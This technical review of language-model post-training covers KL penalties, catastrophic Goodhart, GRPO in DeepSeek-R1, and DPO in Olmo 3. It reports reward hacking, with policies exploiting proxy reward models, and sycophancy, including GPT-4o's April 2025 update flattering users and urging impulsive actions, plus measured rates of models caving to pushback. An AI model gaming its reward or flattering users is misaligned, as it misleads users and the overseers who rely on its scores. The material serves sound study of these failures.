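The researchers warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training. PPO's clipping also slows the policy's drift, so even the runs without a penalty were indirectly restrained. The researchers could not explain why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty.

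The penalty can still be useful despite this finding. Stopping early helps when training would otherwise continue past the peak, which may explain why InstructGPT's human ratings were poor when it was trained for a fixed length with no penalty. Çağatan and Akgün's KL-penalised runs were stable, which is also consistent with early stopping, since their largest penalised model used only a small amount of KL. Another common reason for the penalty is to preserve variety, which the gold score did not measure.

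A penalty can limit the damage from a faulty proxy reward, but it cannot correct the reward itself. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" and recommends correcting the reward. The paper notes that some recent training with rule-based rewards works without the penalty. Developers who use the penalty still have to choose its strength by some measure other than the proxy score, because that score keeps rising after quality has begun to fall.

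### When a small KL gives no protection

A policy very close to the reference model can sometimes still exploit the reward heavily. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this depends on how often the reward model makes extreme errors. They write the proxy reward as the true value plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t, as with a power law, and light-tailed if that probability shrinks at least exponentially fast, as with a bell curve.

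Suppose that rewards above t have probability 1/t³ under the reference model, and that a policy raises their total probability to 10/t. This adds at least about 10 to the average reward, since 10/t × t = 10. With q for the new probability and p for the old one, the cost is

KL = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log( (1 − q)/(1 − p) )

For t = 1,000, the policy gives such an answer 1% of the time and the KL is 0.15 nats. For t = 1,000,000, it does so once in 100,000 answers and the KL is 0.0003 nats. In both cases the average reward rises by 10, but almost all the answers are the same as before. If the extreme rewards come from errors, true quality hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

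With an exponential tail, where rewards above t have probability e^−t, both versions of this policy would incur a penalty of about 10 nats, so the penalty does restrain the policy. The researchers also proved that if the true value and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the true value of the optimal policy grow without limit.

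Researchers looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores of ordinary model-written text roughly followed a bell curve, and a search for strings that the larger model scored too highly found none with a dangerously high score. A policy that wrote the highest-scoring of these strings 1% of the time would drift by more than 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. The search covered a tiny fraction of all possible strings, so it does not rule out rare extreme scores.

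The theorem shows that harmful low-KL policies exist, but training would still have to find one. In the example, the policy would almost never come across a reward that appears once in a billion answers. Capping the reward removes the problem, and a checkable reward of 0 or 1 is already capped. But a cap can create a new error when extreme values are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would learn to ignore very large gains and losses.

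Gao and colleagues' policies declined even though reward models appear to have light tails. The positive result implies that this should not have happened if the errors were independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues therefore suspect that the errors depend on the true value, so that the answers a reward model overrates most are also bad ones. The unnatural summaries from 2020 fit this explanation. Kwa and colleagues also conclude that something besides the KL penalty must help explain why training on imperfect reward models works as well as it does.

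### How the limit depends on the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped but could not find a clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. For M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the gain in true reward grows roughly as

√( min(log M, K) )

Their theory treats answers as random draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best of n such draws is about σ√(2 log n) above the average. A KL budget of K allows about as much selection as choosing the best of e^K answers, which limits the gain to σ√(2K). The number of comparisons sets a second limit, because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and the data doesn't help to choose among the rest. If a fraction p of the answers is relevant to a given prompt, this limit is σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). The lower of the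 two limits applies. The researchers also constructed a set of comparisons and a proxy that come within a factor of about √2 of this bound when both K and the amount of data are large.

Setting the two limits equal gives a rule for choosing the budget, K ≈ log(pM). A smaller budget wastes information in the comparisons, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises the budget by only 2.3 nats. If pM grows from a thousand to a million, the budget doubles from 6.9 to 13.8 nats and the possible gain rises by about 41%.

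To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, paired them, and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they applied best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average gold score across all values of n. They also reweighted the same answers to match the tilted distribution, which imitates ideal KL-penalised training.

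For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain under best-of-n, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. The curve also fit the larger proxies well, explaining 98.9% and 97.2% of the variation, and reweighting gave nearly the same figures. Adding noise that changed about a third of the labels lowered the figure for the smallest proxy to 95.1%.

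These results are strong evidence that returns diminish steeply, but weaker evidence for the square root. For the smallest proxy, plain log M did almost as well with noiseless labels (99.0%) and slightly better with noisy ones (95.4%). The larger proxies favoured the square root more clearly when the labels were noiseless. Each prompt had 300 comparisons, so the number of prompts grew with M, and the experiment does not separate the effect of more comparisons from the effect of more varied ones.

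The budget rule needs more caution than the fitted curve. Developers do not know p, so the rule is more useful for adjusting a budget that already works than for setting the first one. The theoretical limit levels off at large K and does not predict the fall in quality that Gao and colleagues measured. Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy or use human preferences. Reinforcement learning uses KL less efficiently than best-of-n, so a budget calibrated on best-of-n could stop it too soon.

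### GPT-4o in April 2025: a changed mix of rewards

Deployed systems have no gold model to check against, and their reward usually combines several signals. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

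OpenAI trained its updates by supervised fine-tuning on ideal responses, followed by reinforcement learning on a weighted set of reward signals. These covered whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, followed OpenAI's rules for model behaviour, and were liked by users. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so the new signal probably also encouraged sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

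An invented example shows how a moderate change in the weights on two reward signals can reverse a model's behaviour. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give a frank answer or a flattering one. The main signal gives 1 to the frank answer and 0 to the flattering one, and user feedback does the opposite. With weights of 0.7 on the main signal and 0.3 on user feedback, the frank answer gets a reward of 0.7 and the flattering one 0.3. With a KL penalty of strength β = 0.1, the tilted distribution makes the frank answer e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as the flattering one. If the weights change to 0.45 and 0.55, the flattering answer becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the frank one. OpenAI did not publish its reward weights or say whether it used a KL penalty.

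The tests before release did not reveal the problem. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. But the A/B test relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that training had rewarded, so it was poorly suited to detecting a model that pleased users too much. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the user data was positive.

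Gao and colleagues had said that their experiment could not capture this kind of failure, in which the judgements themselves differ from what people would want on reflection. More thumbs-up data would not have corrected it. OpenAI's account is an early assessment, and it does not separate the effect of the new signal from that of other changes, such as the model's use of memories from earlier chats. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on the Sunday after the release and began restoring the previous version on Monday, 28 April. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking future releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

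## DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 2025: reinforcement learning in place of instruction tuning

Policies learn to exploit reward models if training goes on long enough. A program that compares a mathematical answer with the known result is harder to exploit, so training against it can run longer. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1-Zero, a model trained this way directly from a base model, with no demonstrations and no human comparisons. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which also appeared in Nature, describes R1-Zero and its successor, R1. DeepSeek's researchers left out instruction tuning because they suspected that human-written solutions would restrict what the model tried. Such solutions often omit steps like checking a result or reconsidering an approach.

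The base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. The training questions covered mathematics, programming, science and logic, and had answers that a program could check. DeepSeek used a short template to instruct the model to write its reasoning and then its final answer, each between its own pair of markers. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct result and one for using the markers. DeepSeek used no reward models at this point, because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training.

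### GRPO step by step

DeepSeek used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which replaces PPO's second network with a comparison between several answers to the same prompt.

The policy begins by writing a group of answers to one prompt, and a program scores them. R1-Zero wrote 16 at a time, but suppose there are eight, two of them correct, and all eight use the markers properly. The format reward is then the same for every answer and cancels out, which leaves two rewards of 1 and six of 0. GRPO converts these into advantages:

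A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each incorrect answer has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero. As in the basic policy gradient, every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage.

If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight. A single correct answer in a group of 16 has an advantage of +3.87, while each of the 15 incorrect ones has −0.26. In large groups, a prompt that the model solves 5% of the time pushes it towards correct answers 44% as strongly as one that it solves half the time. Without the division, the figure would be 19%.

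GRPO then applies PPO's clipping, which compares an answer's current probability with its probability when sampled and stops rewarding changes once the ratio of the two leaves a set range. InstructGPT's range was 0.8 to 1.2. DeepSeek reports a clip setting of 10 for R1's first round of reinforcement learning, which gives a range of 1 ± 10, or −9 to 11. The ratio can't be negative, so the lower limit never applies, and the upper limit applies only once a good answer has become 11 times as likely. DeepSeek found that tighter limits discarded the gradients of many tokens and hurt performance, while looser ones could make training unstable.

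Finally, GRPO subtracts β times an estimate of the KL divergence. For each answer, the estimate is

u − log u − 1, with u = π_ref(y|x) / π(y|x)

The estimate is 0.19 for an answer twice as likely under the policy as under the reference (u = 0.5), and 0.31 for one half as likely (u = 2). It is never negative and equals KL(π‖π_ref) on average over the policy's answers, although its gradient is biased, as Shah and colleagues found. DeepSeek put the estimate in the objective rather than the reward, partly because PPO's per-token penalty may discourage long answers.

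This KL term restrained R1-Zero very little. DeepSeek set β to 0.001, at which the tilted distribution favours a correct answer over an incorrect one by an extra factor of e¹⁰⁰⁰, even before GRPO rescales the rewards. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, which reset the measured drift to zero. The penalty could slow the policy's drift within each period, but it didn't keep the policy close to the base model over the 10,400-step run.

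GRPO's main advantage over PPO is that it uses fewer computing resources, not that it reaches a better optimum. When DeepSeek compared them on MATH with a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse at its usual setting but came close to GRPO after tuning. PPO relies on predicting the final reward from a partial response, which is especially difficult for long reasoning because the model may later abandon what it wrote at the start.

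### What R1-Zero learned, and what went wrong

On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. On the hardest level of MATH, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

The answers also grew much longer. Words associated with reconsidering, such as "mistake", "however" and "check", became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" hardly appeared in early training and became common after about 8,000 steps. DeepSeek did not directly reward any of these words, but solutions that contained checks were presumably correct more often. Part of the late improvement came from doubling the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, when both answer length and accuracy jumped.

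R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single answer. DeepSeek attributes the mixing to pretraining on both languages, and the reward did not favour answers that kept to one. The training also did little to improve performance on tasks outside its narrow range. R1-Zero scored 46.6 on IF-Eval, a test of following explicit formatting instructions, compared with 58.6 for its base model and 86.1 for DeepSeek-V3, the version of that base model that DeepSeek had instruction-tuned in the usual way.

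### How R1 put the supervised stages back

DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model in four stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a few thousand examples to give the model a readable style. Most of the content in these examples came from R1-Zero. DeepSeek sampled R1-Zero's solutions and kept those that were correct and legible. Annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results.

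DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning with checkable rewards to improve the model's reasoning. It added a reward for the share of words in the target language, which stopped the model from mixing languages. In a test on a smaller model, this reward slightly lowered coding performance.

DeepSeek then returned to the base model and fine-tuned it on about 800,000 examples to broaden its abilities. Around 600,000 were correct solutions sampled from the model it had just trained, and the rest covered writing, factual questions, translation and other tasks that are hard for a program to check.

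A second round of reinforcement learning combined checkable rewards with reward models for helpfulness and safety, so that the model would also suit people's preferences. Only the last 400 of its 1,700 steps used the preference rewards. DeepSeek had found that with longer training the policy could exploit these rewards, which rose while performance on programming problems fell.

| | R1-Zero | R1 after first SFT | After first reinforcement learning | After second SFT | Finished R1 |
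|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IF-Eval, following instructions | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2, general chat | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Aider-Polyglot, code editing | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |

After training on the small first set of demonstrations, the model scored 19 points below R1-Zero on AIME, and reinforcement learning recovered most of the difference. The finished R1 scored only two points above R1-Zero on AIME and below it on GPQA Diamond, which tests graduate-level science (71.5 against 75.8). Its large gains were in following instructions, chat and practical coding, so the supervised stages mostly added qualities that the checkable reward did not measure.

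### The arithmetic of exploration

For most models, a more basic reason to begin with SFT is that reinforcement learning needs some correct answers to learn from. Suppose a correct answer has a probability of one in a million, and the policy writes 64 answers to each prompt. On average, only about one prompt in 15,625 produces a correct answer. All the other groups contain only failures, so their advantages are zero. If SFT first raises the probability to 5%, the policy writes an average of 3.2 correct answers per prompt, and 96% of prompts produce at least one.

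R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers during training. An answer with a probability of one in a million would have appeared about five times in the entire run, while one with a probability of 5% would have appeared about 26 times in each step.

A model's chance of completing a task with many stages is normally very small. If a task has 20 stages and the model gets each one right half the time, it completes the whole task about once in a million attempts. If demonstrations raise its success rate at each stage to 86%, it completes the whole task about 5% of the time. Imitation can make this change quickly even when the model initially gives the demonstrated answers a low probability, which is the main mechanical reason for putting SFT first.

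For example, in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), a study of agents that choose between software tools, researchers ran GRPO directly on a four-billion-parameter reasoning model. The tasks required several rounds of tool calls. The reward soon fell almost to zero and stayed there, because the model struggled even to write valid tool calls. When the researchers started from a version already trained with SFT on such tasks, the reward rose steadily.

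Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, isolates the effect in a small artificial task. One operation rotates a string of five digits, and another adds three to its first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Qu taught three small models each operation separately, then tested them on sequences of two to four operations. All three performed the single operations almost perfectly, but none solved any of the 150 test sequences in 64 attempts each. After GRPO, two models still scored zero, while the third, a version of Google's Gemma, reached 48%. Before GRPO, the Gemma model had solved six of the 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 attempts, and this rate of roughly one success in 20,000 answers was enough for it to begin learning.

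A few demonstrations also helped the models that had failed. After SFT on 100 examples of complete sequences, one of them solved 6% of the test problems on the first attempt, and GRPO then raised this to 45%.

### Why R1-Zero could start without demonstrations

DeepSeek's base model already solved 15.6% of AIME problems on the first attempt. At that rate, a group of 16 answers contains 2.5 correct ones on average. Some problems were much harder than average, but the training questions started at the level of regional contests, so the model could earn rewards early and apply what it learned to harder questions. The template also made the model more likely to give an answer at all.

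R1-Zero skipped instruction tuning, but its base model had probably learned some of the same things in pretraining, where it saw many examples of questions followed by answers. DeepSeek reports that it trained V3-Base on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic text. Some of the web pages, however, contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and the data included a large amount of mathematics, code and worked reasoning. According to DeepSeek, this exposure let the base model produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could select.

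DeepSeek also tested whether such training requires text from earlier reasoning models. It applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model that Alibaba released before OpenAI's first reasoning model. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. Text from reasoning models is therefore not essential, although Qwen2-Math-7B was pretrained on a great deal of mathematics.

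Earlier attempts with smaller models, of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, had failed. Both models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. DeepSeek concludes that reinforcement learning from a base model needs a large model. The success with Qwen2-Math-7B suggests that the content of pretraining matters as well as size. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a model from scratch and reached a similar conclusion in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*. On harder problems, targeted pretraining data helped later reinforcement learning more than a larger model did.

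For a smaller model, imitating a stronger one can work better than reinforcement learning. DeepSeek ran more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on a base model with 32 billion parameters, which then scored 47.0% on AIME 2024. The same base model scored 72.6% after supervised fine-tuning alone on the 800,000 examples from R1's development.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

If training can reinforce only what the model already writes, it may never teach anything new. Researchers test this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability p,

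pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 rises from 6% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model has a more than 99% chance of solving both, while the trained model solves only the first.

According to Qu's summary, Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained with checkable rewards did much better than their base models on a single attempt (pass@1), but that the base models often caught up when given enough attempts. They concluded that the training mostly reweights solutions that the base model can already produce. The researchers behind ProRL, a 2025 project on prolonged reinforcement learning, took the opposite view. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM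 Reasoning* (2026), those who hold this view argue that a model can find new solutions if it is given unfamiliar tasks and enough training time.

The measure has weaknesses at large k, because a correct answer after very many attempts may be due more to luck than to reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a 63% chance of getting the right one at least once in 1,000 attempts.

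What should count as a new ability is also unclear. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) says ability expands when a model solves a problem that the base model could not solve in any number of attempts. Taken literally, this can almost never happen, because a softmax gives every possible answer some probability. Any practical boundary depends on how many attempts one allows, and a model that goes from one success in a billion attempts to one in two has in practice gained an ability.

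Some results from 2026 support the reweighting view. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, but it also solved them 23.5% of the time on a single random attempt, so they were already easy for it to solve in a few tries. The study also found that most of the early improvement came from better formatting, while another 2,000 steps of training produced a modest real gain in reasoning.

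Other results go beyond reweighting. In Qu's experiment, the Gemma model went from solving no test problems in 64 attempts to solving half of them. Another model, which had SFT on 300 complete sequences, rose from 53% to 97% at pass@64. Where success was already common, most of the gain was at pass@1, although pass@64 had little room to rise. Bansal and colleagues found that reinforcement learning widened the range of a base model's answers when applied directly, and narrowed it only when SFT came first. The order of the stages may therefore explain part of the disagreement.

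The limit that Yue and colleagues found describes training on problems that the base model can already sometimes solve, where the update favours common solutions and can lose rare ones. It is not a general law. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) traces the limit to exploration, because problems at the edge of a model's ability produce no correct rollouts to learn from. It proposes a curriculum, meaning a planned order of training tasks, to overcome the limit. The survey of reward modelling describes a similar consensus that training sharpens what the model already does well but may unlock new behaviour near the edge of its competence.

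### When a supervised start helps

Several research groups have tried to avoid separate stages by mixing the two kinds of training. LUFFY, for example, adds solutions written by a stronger model to the policy's own GRPO rollouts, and ReLIFT alternates between SFT and reinforcement learning. Papers on such methods reported better results than with the usual SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

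Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found that many of these comparisons used faulty baselines. When a training batch is too large for memory, software splits it into parts and adds up their gradients. A bug in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, passed on only the gradients of the first part. A bug in another library, OpenRLHF, gave tokens the wrong weights when the parts had different numbers of tokens. Both bugs weakened the SFT baselines. The DeepSpeed bug did more damage, and the software used for the mixed methods never had it, although early versions did have the weighting bug. Fixing both bugs raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average SFT score on six benchmarks from 48.3 to 54.0.

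After the correction, SFT followed by reinforcement learning scored 57.0 on mathematics with Qwen, 3.8 points more than the best mixed method. The lead was 22.2 points with Llama-3.1-8B, whose pretraining contained less mathematics. The training rewards may explain the difference. Llama's reward started at about 60% when reinforcement learning followed SFT, but with LUFFY and ReLIFT it started near zero and never passed 30% in 500 steps. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, so it had less to gain from a separate supervised stage.

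The correction is convincing for the published comparisons, but it doesn't show that every model needs SFT. Limozin and colleagues compared the usual order, SFT followed by reinforcement learning, with mixed methods but not with reinforcement learning straight from the base model. Their demonstrations also came from DeepSeek-R1, so SFT trained the model on the reasoning of a much stronger one. One mixed method still scored higher on tests outside mathematics, 62.5 against 59.9. Bansal and colleagues found that direct reinforcement learning often matched the two-stage sequence, even on early pretraining checkpoints. The advice in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits both results. It calls SFT essential when the model can't produce enough correct answers, but warns that SFT may reduce generalisation.

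Too much SFT can also make later reinforcement learning less effective. In the four-answer example, every step of imitating B made the better answer D less likely. *SignalReasoner* (2026) reports that 3-billion-parameter models were clearly less accurate when reinforcement learning started from the last SFT checkpoint than when it started from an earlier one. It attributes this to a loss of variety, which left the policy with too little to explore.

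Stopping supervised training very early is no better if the model has not yet learned the task. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter model started reinforcement learning after 1, 8 or 16 passes through the demonstrations. Reinforcement learning collapsed when it started after 1 or 16 passes, even though the model was more accurate after 16 passes than after 8. The gap between the probabilities computed by the training software and those computed by the software that generated the answers was also about five times as large after 16 passes, which may have contributed to the collapse.

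Accuracy after SFT is therefore a poor guide to which model reinforcement learning should start from. *PriFT* (2026) compared several kinds of SFT. One that reweights tokens during training produced a stronger model than ordinary SFT, but that model gained less from reinforcement learning, especially at pass@16. Qu reports that Kang and colleagues found in 2025 that success over many attempts and loss on held-out examples predicted the final result much better than accuracy after SFT did. In *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe newer forms of SFT that leave some probability on alternative tokens, so that the model can still sample them during reinforcement learning.

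The starting model also affects which solutions training finds, as it did when GPT-2 learned to copy sentences, so the source of the answers in the supervised stage may matter. *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (Acikgoz, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own answers and a stronger model supplies a training signal for every token. A four-billion-parameter model prepared this way reached higher accuracy in later reinforcement learning than the same model prepared with SFT, although both started from similar accuracy, and the gap widened with more training. Differences in the overall variety of the model's answers did not fully explain the advantage. Preparation can also include training on preferences between answers, as Olmo 3's did between SFT and reinforcement learning.

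## Olmo 3 in 2025: reinforcement learning after a separate preference-tuning stage

DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 steps of R1's training, alongside checkable rewards. The Allen Institute for AI trained Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on preferences in a separate stage before reinforcement learning. The institute published the data for every stage and the model from the end of each, so outsiders can measure what each stage changed.

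Olmo 3 takes its order of stages from Tülu 3, the institute's earlier set of models and recipes. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that earlier open recipes, such as Tülu 2 and Zephyr, did well on chat but lagged in mathematics and in following precise instructions. A program can check both skills, so they suit a third stage with checkable rewards.

### The data for each stage

Olmo 3 has a Think version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and an Instruct version, which answers directly. Both go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The Think version uses the following data.

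| Stage | Amount of data | Who writes the answers |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | About 2.3 million examples | Mainly two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 |
| DPO | 150,000 pairs (7B) or 200,000 pairs (32B) | Qwen3 32B writes the preferred answer, Qwen3 0.6B the rejected one |
| Reinforcement learning | About 105,000 prompts | The model itself, eight answers per prompt |

Each DPO pair for the Think version contained one answer from a model with 32 billion parameters and one from a model with 0.6 billion. The researchers assumed that the larger model's answer was better, rather than having each pair judged.

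About four fifths of the prompts for reinforcement learning have checkable rewards. These include mathematics and code prompts, as well as prompts with formatting constraints, where a program checks that the response meets every constraint. The remaining fifth are general chat prompts, for which another language model scores the answer between 0 and 1, sometimes by comparing it with a reference answer.

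The last stage, reinforcement learning, has no KL term, so nothing in the objective pulls the model back towards its starting point. Only the DPO stage uses a reference model. *Olmo 3* describes leaving out the KL term as common practice and reports that this allowed larger updates without causing overoptimisation or unstable training. The algorithm is a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the group's standard deviation, so if two of the eight answers in a group are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Clipping still limits each update, with a range of 0.8 to 1.272 for the probability ratio.

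### Deriving DPO from the tilted distribution

DPO starts from the tilted distribution. Solved for the reward, as in the worked example, its formula is

r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z

where π is the optimal policy for the reward r.

Both rewards in a reward model's comparison loss, −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), contain the same β log Z. Substituting the formula for each reward therefore cancels it and leaves the DPO loss, with y_w for the preferred answer and y_l for the rejected one:

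loss = −log σ( β log( π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

Only the policy is unknown here, so training can adjust it directly on stored pairs. With m for the difference inside σ, the step that lowers the loss is

step = β σ(−m) × ( ∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x) )

This combines an imitation step towards the preferred answer with an equal step away from the rejected one. The factor σ(−m) starts at 0.5, when the policy equals the reference, and shrinks as training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

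In the four-answer example, suppose a judge prefers D, the best answer, to B, which is merely correct. With β = 1, DPO's first step changes the scores of A, B, C and D by (0, −0.50, 0, +0.50). The step would be the same size however rarely the model wrote D, whereas reinforcement learning can reward D only when it appears in a rollout. But this step gives probabilities of 0.547, 0.199, 0.164 and 0.090, which makes the wrong answer, A, more likely and lowers the expected reward from 0.55 to 0.54. The preference pair doesn't include A, and DPO doesn't sample the model's answers, so the step doesn't take into account that the model writes A half the time. Reinforcement learning would have scored A in about half of its rollouts and made it less likely.

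DPO shares the reference model and β with KL-penalised reinforcement learning, but it does not use fresh answers from the current model. In the Think version's pairs, neither answer comes from the model being trained. Because it does not generate answers during training, DPO also needs much less computing. During reinforcement learning on the 32-billion-parameter Think model, generating answers took about five times as much computing as training on them.

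In DPO, β determines how far the policy must move to fit a preference. If judges prefer one answer 73% of the time, the best fit is m = 1, and a smaller β requires a larger change in probabilities to reach it. But when a pair has only one label, the loss keeps falling as m grows, so β alone doesn't limit how far the policy moves. The researchers therefore also tuned the number of pairs. In tests for the Instruct version, chat and logic-puzzle scores stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while AIME scores were still rising.

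Olmo 3 also divides each log-ratio by the length of the answer in tokens and sets β to 5. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, this is equivalent to a β of 0.005 on the whole answer. The division prevents long answers from having large log-ratios just because they are long, but the derivation from the tilted distribution then no longer holds exactly.

### The same answers, imitated or contrasted

The Olmo researchers tested whether the preferred answers alone were enough. They took a development version of the 7-billion-parameter Think model after SFT and trained one copy with more SFT on the answers from Qwen3 32B, and another with DPO on those answers paired with the ones from Qwen3 0.6B.

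| | Average of ten benchmarks | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench (programming) | IF-Eval (formatting instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| More SFT on the preferred answers | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

Further training by imitation lowered all ten benchmark scores, while DPO raised seven and lowered three, including IF-Eval. The researchers suspect that imitation failed because the new answers were weaker than those the model had already learned from, but they did not test this. The explanation is a little surprising, since Qwen3 32B, which wrote the new answers, averages 83.2 on the same benchmarks.

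Olmo 3 explains DPO's success by arguing that the difference between the two answers matters more than the quality of either. It calls this delta learning, after an earlier paper by Geng and colleagues. This could work because the two answers' gradients in a DPO step tend to cancel where the answers share features, such as layout, leaving the direction from the worse answer to the better one. A preferred answer can then be useful even if the model could already write a better one.

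Experiments with the Instruct version support this. The researchers first tried to improve an older set of preference pairs by using stronger models to write the answers and a stronger judge. The average score after DPO was 55.4, against 55.5 with the old pairs, apparently because all the answers were now good and the pairs had little contrast. The researchers then made the rejected answers worse. The average rose to 56.3 when weak models always wrote some of the candidates, and to 57.4 when the worst candidate was always rejected. Pairs from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B alone gave 57.6, and combining them with the judged pairs gave 60.4.

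These results show that preference tuning works better when the rejected answers are worse, for two possible reasons. A larger gap between the chosen and rejected answers gives training a clearer direction, and it also makes the label more reliable, because a very weak model seldom writes the better answer. The experiments do not separate these effects.

DPO also trains a model on unintended differences between the preferred and rejected answers, such as length. The larger Qwen model tends to write more, and in a fifth of the Instruct version's Qwen pairs, the preferred answer was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. DPO on such pairs makes a model wordier as well as better. For the Instruct version's chat data, the researchers kept only pairs in which the two answers differed in length by no more than 100 tokens.

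### Sycophancy from neutral-looking pairs

Length is easy to measure and filter, but other differences between the two teachers are harder to find. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, traced one of them, sycophancy, through the stages of the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly, then objected with a remark such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." The sycophancy rate is the share of cases in which the model switched to a wrong answer, averaged over 11 such remarks.

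| | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 12.5% | 31.6% | 33.0% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 11.4% | 7.0% | 5.3% |

The rate at which Olmo 3 gave in to the user more than doubled during DPO and hardly changed afterwards. The increase depended on how hard the user pushed. When the user named a wrong answer, Olmo 3 gave in 94% to 98% of the time after every stage, so DPO made no visible difference in that case.

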